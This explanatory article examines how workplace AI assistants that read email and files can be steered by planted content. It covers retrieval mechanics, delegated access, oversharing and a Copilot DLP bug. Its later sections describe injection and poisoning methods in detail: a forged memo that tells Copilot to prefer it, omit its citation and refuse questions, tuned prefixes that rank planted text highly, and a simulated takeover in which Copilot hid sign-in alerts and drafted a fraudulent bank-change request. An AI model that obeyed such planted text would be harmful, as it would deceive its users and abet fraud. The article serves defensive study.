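# Insider-style threats from workplace AI assistants that read email and documents

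## How a workplace assistant finds, answers and cites

A workplace assistant is an AI system that answers questions and drafts text from an organisation's own email, files, chats and calendars. When an employee types a question, the system searches the material that the employee has permission to open, and a language model writes a reply with links to its sources. The reply depends on what the search finds, so anyone who can add text to that material, such as a colleague who shares a document or a stranger who sends an email, has some influence over what the employee reads.

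Security researchers liken the result to an insider threat, the old problem of people who misuse the access their job gives them. The likeness is looser than it sounds, because the assistant needs no grudge and no plan. It sits inside the organisation, staff trust it, and somebody else can steer it; "insider-style" is shorthand for that combination. (A model that pursued aims of its own against its operator would be a different danger, with different remedies.)

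Suppose an accounts clerk has an invoice to pay and asks the assistant, "What are the bank details of our supplier?"

### The products and their reach

The clerk's employer most likely bought the assistant from the company that already runs its email. Microsoft 365 Copilot works inside Word, PowerPoint and the rest of Microsoft's office suite. Microsoft (2026) reported over 30 million paid seats, or individual licences, on its 29 July earnings call. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats*, reported half that number in January, when Microsoft 365 had 450 million commercial subscribers. The count therefore doubled in six months but still covers only about one subscriber in fifteen. Among individual customers, NHS England is rolling Copilot out to 505,000 clinicians and staff, and HSBC has committed to 200,000 seats.

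The number of seats measures licences, not use. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*, noted that Microsoft gave no new user number in October. Instead, it said daily users had grown nearly 50% quarter over quarter and more than fivefold year over year, without giving the underlying counts.

Google sells Gemini Enterprise, which connects its Gemini models to a company's systems, and also builds Gemini into Workspace, its email and document suite. Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, said nearly 90% of Fortune 100 companies use Gemini Enterprise. That figure doesn't show how many people use it at each company. The latest seat count, more than eight million paid seats, is older and comes from Google's *Q4 earnings call* remarks in February 2026.

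OpenAI's counterpart is Company Knowledge, a plugin that lets ChatGPT search the work apps a customer has connected, such as Slack, SharePoint or Google Drive. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI 2025 report* (2025) reports more than 7 million workplace seats across ChatGPT as a whole. There is no public figure for how many of those users have connected their company's mail and files.

### The search

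When the clerk submits a question, Copilot first searches the organisation's data and adds what it finds to the question, a step Microsoft calls grounding in its description of the product's architecture. It then sends the enlarged prompt to the language model. The search runs through Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs reach a customer's mail, chats and documents, and covers only what the clerk herself could open. She can also switch it off. According to Microsoft's *What information does Copilot use to answer my prompt?*, access to work data is on by default for people with the paid licence, and without that access Copilot answers from the web and from whatever the user attaches.

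The general name for this design is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a method in which a system first searches for relevant passages and then has a language model write an answer from them. RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *ConfusedPilot*, a security study of Copilot, describe the usual machinery. The system cuts each document into blocks of text, called chunks, and converts every chunk into an embedding: a long list of numbers, computed so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The question goes through the same conversion. The system then compares the lists and retrieves the chunks that lie closest to the question. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, taken as vectors:

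$$\text{sim}(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

Here $q$ is the embedding of the question and $d$ is the embedding of a chunk. A value near 1 means that the two point in almost the same direction. RoyChowdhury and colleagues, writing as outsiders, said that to the best of their knowledge Copilot uses embeddings of this kind for retrieval.

The formula includes no term for who wrote the chunk or whether it is true. For the clerk's question, a genuine letter from the supplier, a two-year-old invoice and a forged change-of-bank notice all cover the same subject in similar words, so all three should score well.

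Commercial products do use other signals. OpenAI's announcement, *Work smarter with your company knowledge in ChatGPT*, describes a system that runs several searches to resolve conflicting details and ranks sources by recency and quality. Ranking by recency helps the clerk if the supplier really has changed its account, but it would also favour a forgery that arrived this morning. The search can also go wrong without an attacker. Microsoft warns that Copilot may give an outdated answer when a user points it at an earlier version of a file. The clerk would then get the number of an account that the supplier has closed.

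### The answer and its citation

The retrieved passages from mail and files go into the context, which is all the text the model reads before it answers. The context also includes the vendor's standing instructions and the clerk's question. Copilot then processes the model's reply before showing it to the clerk. Microsoft lists further calls to Microsoft Graph at this stage, along with "responsible AI" checks and reviews for security, compliance and privacy, but no step to confirm the account number with the supplier.

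The assistant replies with a sentence or two and a citation, which is a numbered reference or link to the source of a statement. RoyChowdhury and colleagues give a harmless example from an invented company. A sales director asks Copilot about jacket sales in one region. Copilot names a memo and its author, repeats the memo's revenue figures for three districts, mentions the plan to expand, and ends with a link to the memo. The clerk would likewise get an account number with a link to the email or file that contained it.

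Vendors have presented source links both as a reason to trust an answer and as a way to check it. At launch, OpenAI promised citations with every response so that users could see where information came from "and trust the results". OpenAI's current help article, *Company knowledge in ChatGPT*, is more cautious. It refers to answers that include source links, and tells readers to open the links and check the details before relying on the information. Microsoft also advises users to review the sources and confirm critical details before they act.

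A reader who opens the link can see where a statement appears, but she also needs its provenance, which is the record of who wrote the item, how it arrived and what has been done to it since. If the link leads to an email, she knows that her mailbox holds an email with those bank details, but not yet that the supplier sent it.

A sensitivity label is a tag on a file or email, such as "Confidential", that governs how people and programs handle it. Other controls can act on the label, for instance by restricting who may open or forward the item. The label does not show whether the item is genuine, and it may even make a forged bank notice in a folder of confidential supplier files look more official.

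### Instructions and data in one stream

The vendor's rules, the clerk's question and the excerpts all reach the model as one stream of text. Developers can put markers around the excerpts and train the model to treat the text between them as information, not instructions. This helps, but it is only a learned tendency, and no separate mechanism enforces it the way an operating system enforces file permissions.

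That gap makes indirect prompt injection possible, in which a model reads text placed in an email, document or web page and treats it as an instruction. In direct injection, a user types the manipulative prompt into the chat window. RoyChowdhury and colleagues point out that this user is usually also the one who sees the response, so the damage tends to be limited to him, whereas when a company's assistant retrieves documents, one person writes the text and another reads the answer. They also distinguish indirect injection from data poisoning, where an attacker corrupts the examples from which a model learns. Placing a document on a shared drive does not change the model's weights, which in their view makes such an attack easier to mount and harder to trace.

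Zenity Labs' *Copilot Vulnerable to RCE* (2024) compares the problem to remote code execution (RCE), a flaw that lets an attacker run their own program on someone else's machine. Both require that an outsider can get data into the application, that the application treats that data as instructions, and that it has powers that make the mistake harmful. Zenity sells security products for AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in raising alarm. Its findings about Copilot's defences describe the product as it stood in August 2024, but the comparison does not depend on the product's version. Zenity predicted that companies would manage the problem without ever solving it, for as long as AI applications lacked a strong boundary between data and instructions.

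Assistants have gained more powers since then. Zenity described an orchestrator, the part of the assistant that decides which functions to call (search the company's data, search the web, perhaps send an email) and in what order. In June 2026 Microsoft made Copilot Cowork, which carries out multi-step tasks, generally available. If an assistant gives the clerk a wrong account number, she still has to make the payment herself, but if it can also fill in the payment form, she has less to do and fewer chances to notice the error.

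Planted content is false information or hidden instructions that an attacker puts where the assistant will retrieve them. The term is broader than injection because it also covers text that is merely false. For example, a forged notice might contain only the words "our bank details have changed" and an account number. The model summarises it correctly, and the clerk pays a criminal. A filter that caught every injection would let this notice through because it contains no instruction to the model.

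### The confused deputy

Computer security has had a name for part of this problem since 1988, when the programmer Norm Hardy published "The Confused Deputy", about an incident on a commercial time-sharing computer. The machine had a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run. The compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operators had given it authority to write files there. The same directory held the billing records. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive its debugging output, and one user named the billing file. He had no right to write to that file, but the operating system checked the compiler's authority instead of his and let it overwrite the billing records.

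Nobody had broken in, and every permission check worked as intended. The compiler used the operators' authority for its statistics and was supposed to use the customer's authority for the output, but the request did not specify which applied. A confused deputy is a program with more authority than an attacker, who manipulates it into using that authority for him. Hardy's remedy was to require the user to supply the right to write to a file along with its name, so that the name alone would not be enough.

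"ConfusedPilot", a study by RoyChowdhury and colleagues, applies the term "confused deputy" to Copilot. The assistant can search a clerk's mailbox because it acts for the clerk. A stranger cannot, but if a sentence in the stranger's email redirects the assistant's search, the stranger is indirectly using the clerk's access.

The comparison with Hardy's case is imperfect because his user ran the compiler himself, while here the victim runs the assistant and the attacker's text is already in place when she asks her question. Hardy's remedy also does not carry over directly, since a system can check a file name against a list of rights but cannot do the same with a paragraph of prose. The forged bank notice stretches the comparison further because its author gains no access to any file. He exploits the clerk's trust in the assistant. The clerk might have looked twice at an unexpected email,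 but sees a short answer from the company's own system. RoyChowdhury and colleagues count this as the same kind of attack because their definition of a compromised response includes false or one-sided information as well as leaked secrets.

### Who can steer the assistant

An outsider who sends a message needs the least access. Zenity Labs listed email, Teams messages and calendar invitations as ways to reach the assistant, and reported that the recipient did not have to open them. The sender has to guess roughly what the victim will ask, though not the wording, and the prompts that vendors suggest to new users make guessing easier. In an accounts department, for example, someone will eventually look up a supplier's bank details. However, the message carries an external address, which a person or a filter can notice.

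In the threat model of RoyChowdhury and colleagues, the attacker is an employee who stores a false but plausible file on the company drive and gives coworkers, and therefore their assistants, access to it. The attacker needs no rights to the victim's other files. The researchers complained in 2024 that vendors' security documentation dealt mainly with outside parties and offered little on this case. The file lists a real coworker as its owner, which makes it more believable than a stranger's email but also gives investigators a name to start from.

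A thief who controls an account has taken over the mailbox or login of a real person, either an employee or someone at the supplier. The other two attackers don't need a stolen account. Zenity Labs' *Links and materials for Your Copilot Is My Insider*, the abstract of a 2025 conference talk, stresses that an attacker can turn Copilot into a malicious insider without compromising any account. But a stolen account lets the thief do more. He can use an employee's login to question the assistant directly and get any information that employee is allowed to see. If he controls the supplier's mailbox, he can send new bank details from the correct address, as a reply in the clerk's years-long correspondence with the supplier, and checking the sender's address will not reveal the fraud.

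## How the assistant inherits its user's access rights

The assistant can read only what the user's account can read, an arrangement known as delegated access. A thief who takes over the account gets the same access. How much the thief can read through the assistant therefore depends on permissions that people set over many years, often for reasons unrelated to AI.

### Delegated access step by step

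Copilot queries Microsoft Graph in the user's name, and Graph applies the same role-based rules as when the user opens a file directly. Microsoft requires the user to have at least view permission. Graph checks permissions during the search, before any retrieved text reaches the language model, so the model plays no part in deciding who may read what. Microsoft kept this rule when it updated its guidance on 18 August, according to Collab365's *Microsoft details what Copilot can access and retain*.

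Copilot's access doesn't exactly match the clerk's. A sensitivity label can encrypt a file, and Microsoft then requires her to have both the right to view it and the EXTRACT right, which covers copying content out, before Copilot can use it. Microsoft also says that Copilot's semantic index, the part of its search that works by meaning, leaves out mailboxes that a colleague has delegated to her, so she might be able to open her manager's inbox even though the index doesn't cover it.

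Developers could instead give an application a standing right to read everything. Microsoft engineers call this a common mistake with SharePoint, the company's file-sharing system, where a single broad permission exposes all of a customer's sites. Their pipeline copies each document's list of permitted readers into the search index along with the text. Delegated access avoids this mistake, but the assistant still inherits any errors in the clerk's own permissions.

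### Assistants that connect from outside

Google's Gemini Enterprise and OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise can read a company's SharePoint files through connectors, integrations that let one company's software call another's. Microsoft's whitepaper *Security risks for customers using other AI tools* explains how most connectors work. The user signs in with her Microsoft account and consents to the application. The outside service receives an access token, a digital credential that represents both her and the application. The service presents the token to Microsoft's servers, which return the files she has permission to read.

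Some connectors fetch a file when the clerk asks a question, so Microsoft's servers check her current permissions. Others copy files into the vendor's own store in advance to make searching faster. If the clerk changes departments on Monday and loses access to the supplier contracts, but the connector last synchronised on Sunday, the assistant may keep answering from those contracts until the connector synchronises again.

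On 18 May 2026 Microsoft asked four products, including Anthropic's Claude Enterprise, to summarise the same SharePoint file, and varied the file's protection.

| Condition of the file | Microsoft 365 Copilot | ChatGPT Enterprise | Gemini Enterprise | Claude Enterprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User has no access | No access | No access | No access | No access |
| User has access; no label or sensitive data | Read it | Read it | Read it | Read it |
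| Label, plus a data-loss rule that blocks Copilot | Blocked | Read it | Read it | Read it |
| Label with encryption; user has access | Read it | Did not decrypt | Did not decrypt | Did not decrypt |
| Site restricted to a group that excludes the user | No access | No access | No access | Gave a summary from search metadata |

When the user had no access, all four products respected that, although ChatGPT and Gemini, when used with a synchronising connector, apply the user's rights as of the last synchronisation. An administrator had set the data-loss rule to block Copilot, so there was little reason to expect it to stop another company's product. That row of the table is therefore less damaging to Microsoft's rivals than it looks, but it matters to a customer who thinks the rule keeps a file away from AI in general. Claude's summary from metadata is more of a problem, because the site's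 restrictions denied this user access.

Microsoft sells one of the four products and chose the test conditions. It tested only SharePoint files, so the results don't cover email or show how Gemini treats files in Google Drive.

### One forgotten link

Delegated access makes the assistant's reach a matter of set arithmetic. For a user $u$, the readable set is

$$R(u)=D(u)\;\cup\bigcup_{g\in G(u)}D(g)\;\cup\;L$$

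Here $D(u)$ contains the items that $u$ owns or that someone has shared with her by name, $G(u)$ is the set of groups she belongs to, $D(g)$ contains the items shared with group $g$, and $L$ contains every item with a link that works for the whole organisation. Because the full set is a union, one careless grant is enough to add an item to it.

In a company of 300 people, a clerk can read four items: her own notes, the supplier list and the unpaid invoices (both through the accounts group), and a holiday rota that somebody shared with everyone. A payroll officer then has to get the salary review to several managers before a meeting. The quickest way is a link that works for anyone in the company, so he pastes one into the invitation and forgets about it after the meeting. The clerk can now read five items, and the number of people who can open the review has gone from the four in payroll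 to all 300.

This is oversharing, where file permissions are wider than the owner intended or the work requires. Even so, Copilot may not find the salary review for everyone who can read it. According to Microsoft, a file shared through an organisation-wide link enters a user's personal index only when she opens the link, and the link does not add the file to the index that serves the whole company. If the clerk was on the invitation and opened the link once, a question about pay in October could bring up the file. Copilot shouldn't find it for a colleague who never opened the link, even though he has the same right to read it.

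If the payroll officer had instead stored the PDF on a site open to all staff, nobody would need to click anything for it to appear in their searches. Microsoft builds the company-wide index from text-based SharePoint files and shows each file in search results to any user who already has access to it. A single site setting could therefore let the salary review appear in 300 people's searches.

### Search by meaning removes the cover of obscurity

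People made the payroll officer's mistake long before AI assistants existed, but the damage was limited because a colleague had to know the file existed or guess a word in it. A keyword search for "what do team leaders earn" may well miss a salary review titled "FY26 comp bands final", but a search by meaning can connect the two. Microsoft gives the example of a user looking for an email in which a colleague praised a vendor's design work, where the system widens the search to related words such as "elated" and "amazed". Directions on Microsoft (2025), an analyst report, likewise observed that users can describe what they want without knowing specific keywords.

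A clerk might ask for help with a staffing budget and, without prying, get an answer that includes her manager's salary. If she reads a summary instead of opening the file, she may also miss a warning in its heading.

Directions on Microsoft reported that most files in Copilot's search results carry a "Who can see this?" option that lets users manage permissions. If an owner comes across his own salary review in the results and checks this option, he can close the link.

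### How common oversharing is

Independent measurements of oversharing are hard to find. *Microsoft Copilot Is Reading Your Confidential Emails*, a blog post by the vendor Bastion, reports that 16% of business-critical data is overshared and that the average organisation has 802,000 files at risk. These figures deserve caution because they come from a vendor, and "business-critical" and "at risk" can mean many things. A few very large companies can also raise an average considerably, and 802,000 files could be most of one company's holdings or a small fraction of another's.

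Neither figure measures how often an assistant has shown an overshared file to someone who shouldn't have seen it, and the evidence on that is mainly anecdotal. In *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, Microsoft researchers (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025) cite a November 2024 press report that customers had discovered Copilot could let them read HR documents and chief executives' emails.

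A more useful measure would compare how many people can open each sensitive file with how many need to. In the salary example, 300 people can open the file, but only four need to. A company can start measuring this with SharePoint's data access governance reports, which list sites with potentially overshared content.

### The fault in Copilot's data-loss rules

Even when every permission is set correctly, a company may not want its assistant to use everything an employee can read. A lawyer needs access to her own confidential memos, but her firm may have promised a client that no AI will process them. Data loss prevention (DLP) rules are meant to handle such cases. An administrator selects sensitivity labels, and Copilot should then exclude any item with one of those labels. The assistant should therefore work from $R(u)\setminus B$, where $R(u)$ is the set of items the user can read and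 $B$ is the set of blocked items.

Microsoft told customers that it planned to preview the rule for email in June 2025 and release it generally in August, and that the rule would protect only mail sent on or after 1 January 2025. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) reports that customers first complained on 21 January 2026 that Copilot Chat was using email labelled confidential despite the rule, and that Microsoft issued advisory CW1226324 on 3 February. The advisory blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders appeared unaffected. By 10 February a fix was rolling out, and by 20 February it had reached most of the affected environments, TechInformed reported. Microsoft's public notices gave neither the date the defect first appeared nor the number of customers and emails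 involved.

In a statement to ITPro, quoted in *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, Microsoft said the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see", but conceded that Copilot should have excluded the protected content. The defence is sound on access, since a user may read an email she wrote herself and every item therefore stayed inside $R(u)$, the set of items she may read. However, Copilot failed to subtract $B$, the protected content, from that set.

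For many customers, the main purpose of sensitivity labels was to stop the assistant from reading everything its user could. Office Watch's *Microsoft Copilot Bug Read Confidential Emails Without Permission* pointed out that people in law, finance, healthcare and HR may label email specifically to keep it away from AI tools. Freestone (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails*, argued that what mattered was whether the AI had clearance, not whether the user did, and reported that Britain's National Health Service had flagged the bug internally. The bug may also have exposed messages written by other people, because sent replies presumably contain whole threads, as TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* noted.

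Office 365 for IT Pros was milder. It conceded that exposing a draft to its own author matters less, because drafts are personal, but held that "a policy is a policy" and that Microsoft could easily have tested the Sent Items folder before release. After the fix arrived, the site ran its own test with a confidential message about an invented "Project Bunny". Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content, which shows that even a working policy can reveal that a confidential message exists.

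Freestone complains more broadly that the labels, the DLP rules and the assistant all belong to one platform, so a fault there leaves no independent check. He is an executive at Kiteworks, which sells a separate layer of controls. He also wrote that organisations learned of the fault only when Microsoft told them. That is hard to reconcile with customers having reported it first, though most administrators probably had no easy way to notice it.

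### When someone else will read the answer

Delegated access checks the rights of one person. That is enough if she alone reads the answer, but assistants also draft emails, and then the recipient reads it too. Bhatt and colleagues propose that an assistant should use an item only if every participant in the exchange may read it. For a set of participants $P$, the content $C$ that reaches the model must satisfy

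$$C\subseteq\bigcap_{p\in P}R(p)$$

Suppose Alice in sales can open a price list, a delivery schedule and a revenue forecast, while Bob in shipping can open only the price list and the schedule. Bob emails to ask when an order will leave, and Alice tells the assistant to draft a reply. Under delegated access, the assistant can draw on all three documents, so if the forecast mentions the order, a revenue figure could end up in the draft. Under the participant rule, only the price list and the schedule qualify. The assistant may ask for Alice's explicit consent to use the forecast if she reviews drafts before they go out, but it must leave the forecast out if it sends replies by itself. If Bob copies in Charlie, who can open only the schedule, then only the schedule qualifies.

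The argument for the rule is that nobody can reliably tell a malicious request from an honest one by its wording. Alice's manager and an attacker might ask for the revenue figure in the same words, differing only in who they are. Filters that look for suspicious requests sometimes miss them, but a permission check returns the same result every time, even when a hidden instruction in Bob's email has steered the search.

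This certainty makes the assistant less useful. If Bob works for a supplier, he can open almost none of the documents inside Alice's company, and an assistant restricted to the documents they share can do little for her beyond polishing her prose. It could instead ask for her consent each time it needs another document, but she may soon approve by habit. She would at least see from the request which document was about to go into the draft, which she might not otherwise notice.

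The rule also relies on correct permission lists, and Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that lists can be wrong. The forgotten link puts the salary review in both Alice's and Bob's readable sets, so the rule lets it through. It would also let through a forged notice of new bank details that Bob wrote and sent to Alice, because both of them can read it and the rule only protects secrets.

The part of the proposal that covers fine-tuning, in which a company continues a model's training on its own documents, is already in use. A fine-tuned model can repeat or paraphrase its training documents, so Bhatt and colleagues would give it only to people who may open all of them. More documents then mean fewer eligible users. To balance the two, they draw a graph that connects each document to everyone who may open it, and look for a block in which every person connects to every document (a biclique).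 Finding the largest such block is NP-complete, which means that no known method stays fast on every large graph. Their shortcut starts with the group of people on each existing permission list, collects all the documents that the whole group may open, and then adds anyone else who may open all of those documents. Microsoft offers a version of this in Copilot Tuning, its fine-tuning product, but the rule for email is still a proposal.

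### A staged theft

No check on participants helps when an attacker has taken over a participant's account. Barracuda's *AI-enabled email accounts could become the ultimate insider threat*, published in August 2026, describes an attack simulated by the security company's testers. They started from one employee's stolen account and had Copilot hide sign-in alerts from the employee, identify the company's executives and draft a message to the chief executive in the employee's style. The chief executive followed a link in the message, and the testers took over that login session too. From the second account, they asked Copilot for a refresher on recent financial email. Within seconds it produced a list that included a contract payment of $247,500 awaiting final approval. Copilot then drafted a request to the finance team to change bank details, and in the simulation the team complied.

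Barracuda concluded that the assistant created no new privileges. Information about the payment was already in the chief executive's mailbox, and a patient thief could have found it by hand. The assistant made the search faster. This matters because a single alert can expose a thief in the first minutes, and a quick question looks less suspicious than a bulk download of email. Barracuda reported no comparison run without the assistant, so it is unclear how much time the assistant saved.

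The test has other limits. Barracuda sells email security, and the article recommends its products. A finance team's compliance in a staged exercise is weak evidence of how often real staff would pay without a call-back. IDM's *Attackers Weaponise Copilot in Controlled Test* quotes Barracuda's researcher Daniel Avulov as calling assistants "unwitting malicious insiders". He also said that the attack patterns stay the same, so defenders should use the monitoring data they already have and detect intrusions quickly. That data can include Microsoft's audit logs, which can record when a Copilot interaction took place and which items Copilot opened.

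### Narrowing what the assistant can reach

Microsoft advises "just enough access", known to security engineers as least privilege, under which users can reach only the information their jobs require. To apply it, administrators make sharing links work only for specific people by default, hide the option to share with all staff, and use reports to find sites that are too open. For sensitive sites, Microsoft also offers a stricter policy that admits only members of a chosen group and overrides earlier permissions and shared links. That policy would have kept the clerk out of the salary review, however the payroll officer had shared it.

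Permission clean-up is the most thorough remedy because it shrinks $R(u)$ itself, leaving less for a curious colleague, a thief or a manipulated assistant to find. But it is slow, because someone has to decide, site by site, who needs what, while staff keep creating new links. It also cannot remove access that people need. A chief executive who approves payments has to see them, so the $247,500 transfer would have stayed accessible even after the most careful clean-up.

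Restricting search is quicker than repairing permissions. One Microsoft setting temporarily limits Copilot and company-wide search to a list of approved sites while administrators make the repairs. Another, Restricted Content Discovery, hides chosen sites from search, but anyone with permission can still open the files. In Microsoft's test of May 2026, Copilot could still find a file on a hidden site if the user had worked with it recently. Hiding a site mostly makes its files as hard to find as they were before search by meaning, which may be enough to protect a forgotten salary review for a few months.

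Labels protect only the files they have been applied to. In the same test, Copilot read an unlabelled file that contained sensitive types of information. Tony Redmond reported in February, in a forum post titled *Microsoft Extends DLP Policy for Copilot Protection to All Storage Locations* (2026), that the DLP rules that act on labels now cover Office files wherever a user stores them. But these rules can fail even when every label is in place, as CW1226324 showed. Encryption gives firmer protection, because a user without the EXTRACT right can't have Copilot summarise the file. Other products may be less strict. Microsoft found that the ChatGPT and Claude add-ins for Excel summarised an open workbook despite a restriction on extraction.

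*Beyond Zero* (2026) proposes to automate much of this labour. An AI system would maintain a live model of the organisation that records each person's role and seniority, the human in charge of each AI agent, and each document's subject. Access decisions would draw on that model instead of on links that somebody created years ago. The system could withhold the salary review from a clerk in accounts, who has no evident need for it. But it would be estimating who needs what, and some estimates will be wrong. Bhatt and colleagues want to keep this kind of uncertainty out of access control.

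The main objection to all these remedies is that they limit what a manipulated assistant can find, but do not stop anyone from manipulating it through injection. Copilot can still read a stranger's email because the email is in the clerk's own mailbox. Office 365 for IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) describes a separate control, a rule that keeps Copilot from using any message from outside the organisation. However, the rule would also keep Copilot from using genuine emails from the clerk's supplier, and it would not exclude a false file that a colleague has put on the shared drive.

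## How planted content gets into an answer

A false file on the shared drive has no effect until a colleague asks a question that brings it up, and even then the assistant may rely on genuine files instead. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) separated these two hurdles. Under the "retrieval condition", the search must return the planted text for the question the attacker is targeting. Under the "generation condition", the model must give the attacker's answer after reading that text. If an accounts clerk asks for a supplier's bank details, for example, a forged change-of-bank notice must rank near the top of the search results, and the model must then use its details over those in the contract, old invoices and the supplier's real letters.

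The chance that the attack works is the product of two chances:

$$P(\text{success})=P(\text{retrieved})\times P(\text{prevails}\mid\text{retrieved})$$

If the search returns the notice for half of the relevant questions, and the assistant bases its answer on the notice in half of those cases, a quarter of the people who ask get the wrong account number.

The two conditions can conflict. A text that only repeated the clerk's question would match it almost perfectly but contain no account number. Zou and colleagues therefore wrote each planted text in two parts, one that resembles the question and one that contains the false answer.

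Many studies of indirect prompt injection test how a model handles planted text but not whether an ordinary question would retrieve it. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) complain in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* that most tests put the planted text straight into the model's context, for instance by having the user ask about her latest email when that email is the attacker's.

### Why a short forgery can outrank a long contract

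The search ranks passages by cosine similarity: the products of matching coordinates, added up and divided by the lengths of the two vectors. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, and none of them has a neat label. Suppose instead that there are only three: the supplier's name, bank details, and all other matter. The clerk's question concerns the first two, so its embedding is $(1,1,0)$. The genuine contract names the supplier and its account, but most of it deals with delivery, warranties and liability, which gives $(1,1,2)$. The planted email dwells on the supplier and the account and contains little else, which gives $(2,2,1)$. The two similarities are

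$$\text{contract: }\frac{1+1+0}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{6}}\approx 0.58\qquad\text{email: }\frac{2+2+0}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{9}}\approx 0.94$$

The email ranks far above the contract because so much of the contract is about something else. The email's larger numbers don't affect the ranking, since cosine similarity ignores the length of a vector. An email at $(1,1,0.5)$ would also score 0.94.

Splitting documents into chunks helps the contract compete with the forged email. If the payment clause and a little surrounding text form their own chunk, that chunk might come out at $(1,1,0.5)$ and tie with the email. But the search returns several passages to the model. If it returns five, the email is left out only if five genuine passages score higher, and few companies keep five short, separate statements of one supplier's account number. So the model will more likely read the forged email and the payment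 clause together.

Measurements on real search models agree with the toy case. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) tested models that search by comparing embeddings. The models favoured documents that were short, put the relevant fact near the top, repeated the name in the question, or used the question's exact words. *Masking or Mitigating?* (2026), a follow-up on whether rewriting the question reduces these preferences, defines each one using a pair of documents with the same facts. Brevity bias, for example, means that the version with far fewer words gets the higher score. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that this bias arises because the model compresses a whole document into one list of numbers, so unrelated content dilutes the part that answers the question.

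The researchers then combined the biases. For each of 250 questions, they wrote a short decoy that repeated the name in the question but never gave the answer. They paired it with a genuine document that gave the answer in one sentence, with four unrelated sentences before it and four after. The best of the eight search models ranked the genuine document higher in 8.0% of pairs, and the worst in 0.4%. When the researchers added a false answer to the decoy, the search models ranked the decoy higher every time. GPT-4o answered 93.6% of the questions correctly when given the genuine document, but did worse with the false one than with no document.

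These figures describe a worst case. The researchers built the pairs to exploit several weaknesses at once, and real contracts don't contain sentences from unrelated articles. Still, a change-of-bank notice, whether honest or fraudulent, can closely resemble the decoy without being designed to. It is short, opens with the supplier's name, and uses the words a clerk would type.

### Large collections and ordinary questions

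A planted email may surface even among a company's many files. Chang and colleagues tested this on 11 public collections of about 26,000 to 8.8 million documents. For each of 100 questions per collection, they added one planted text and checked whether it reached the top five results. A plain planted instruction never did. They then put a short string of words in front of it, which a program had found by trial and error against the embedding model. With that addition, the text reached the top five for nearly every question in most of the collections. Finding the words cost as little as $0.21 per question.

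The plain version failed because its planted text was a general-purpose command unrelated to any of the questions, so the search was unlikely to return it. A forged notice about the supplier's account would be relevant to the accounts clerk's question. The search therefore probably protects the clerk better against general-purpose instructions than against a specific lie.

Collection size made no visible difference to the tuned attack. Its success depended on competition from genuine documents, which Chang and colleagues measured as the similarity score of the fifth-best genuine document. In a medical collection this score averaged about 0.64, and the attack never failed. In MS MARCO, a large collection of web passages, it averaged 0.82 for the questions where the attack failed and 0.75 where it succeeded. A planted document would face more competition at a company with several short, accurate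 records of each supplier's account than at one whose only record is a clause in a forty-page contract.

The attacker also has to know or guess which embedding model the target uses. Words tuned on a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family got the planted text into the top five results only 10% of the time when the search used OpenAI's model. Words tuned on OpenAI's model carried over better, averaging 74% across the models tested.

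Chang and colleagues tested only embedding search. They did not test hybrid search, which also matches keywords, or reranking, in which a second model rescores the first results, and they acknowledge that either might weaken the attack. These percentages are therefore not reliable estimates for a commercial assistant, which may combine several of these methods.

### ConfusedPilot: winning against the genuine source

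RoyChowdhury and colleagues, at the University of Texas and the security company Symmetry Systems, studied the second hurdle in Microsoft's Copilot in 2024. In their example, the attacker is an employee, Eve, who uses Copilot against her colleagues. Alice has written a genuine memo on fourth-quarter jacket sales. Eve writes another memo on the same subject, with false figures showing steep falls, and shares it with Alice and Bob. Bob then asks Copilot how jacket sales are going.

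The false memo alone failed. Copilot presented both reports, so Bob could see that they disagreed. *Divide and Doubt* (2026), a later study of poisoned retrieval, uses a measure of success that captures why this counts as a failure:

$$S_q=M(y_q^{\star},\hat y_q)\,\bigl[1-M(y_q,\hat y_q)\bigr]$$

Here $y_q^{\star}$ is the false answer to question $q$, $y_q$ is the true one and $\hat y_q$ is the assistant's reply. $M$ is 1 if the reply contains the answer being checked and 0 if it doesn't. Eve's first attempt scores $1\times(1-1)=0$ because the reply contained the true figures beside the false ones.

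Eve then added a sentence to her memo saying that the memo took precedence over all other documents. Copilot answered from her memo alone and never mentioned Alice's, whether the sentence was at the beginning, middle or end. Copilot's search had still found Alice's memo and passed its text to the model. RoyChowdhury and colleagues attribute the result to the lack of a boundary between data and instructions. Their sample replies contain figures that don't match Eve's memo, so they are better evidence of the error's direction than of its size.

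At this stage Bob could still catch Eve, because the reply named her and linked to her memo. Eve then added a request that Copilot not cite the memo, on privacy grounds, and Copilot gave the false information without a source. RoyChowdhury and colleagues argue that Bob will be misled if he trusts the uncited answer, but that Copilot becomes useless to him if he rejects every answer without a citation. They also worry that he may assume a reply without links comes from the model's general knowledge and trust it too much. The claim that Copilot becomes useless seems overstated, since Bob can see that the link is missing and could search by hand.

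A third addition marked the memo's content as confidential. Copilot then refused to answer questions about jacket sales, even though Alice's memo was still there and wasn't marked confidential. A junior employee could use this to keep an executive from getting a sales figure through the assistant, although the executive could still open Alice's memo directly.

To time these effects, the researchers filled a SharePoint drive with documents from HotpotQA, a public set of questions and source texts. They varied the number of genuine documents on the topic from 100 to 500 and planted false documents equal to 1% or 10% of that number. They then asked Copilot the same question repeatedly until its answer changed. With one planted document among 100 genuine ones, false figures replaced the genuine ones in the answer after 74 seconds. With 50 among 500, this took 406 seconds. The delay grew with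 the number of documents, presumably because Copilot had more to index.

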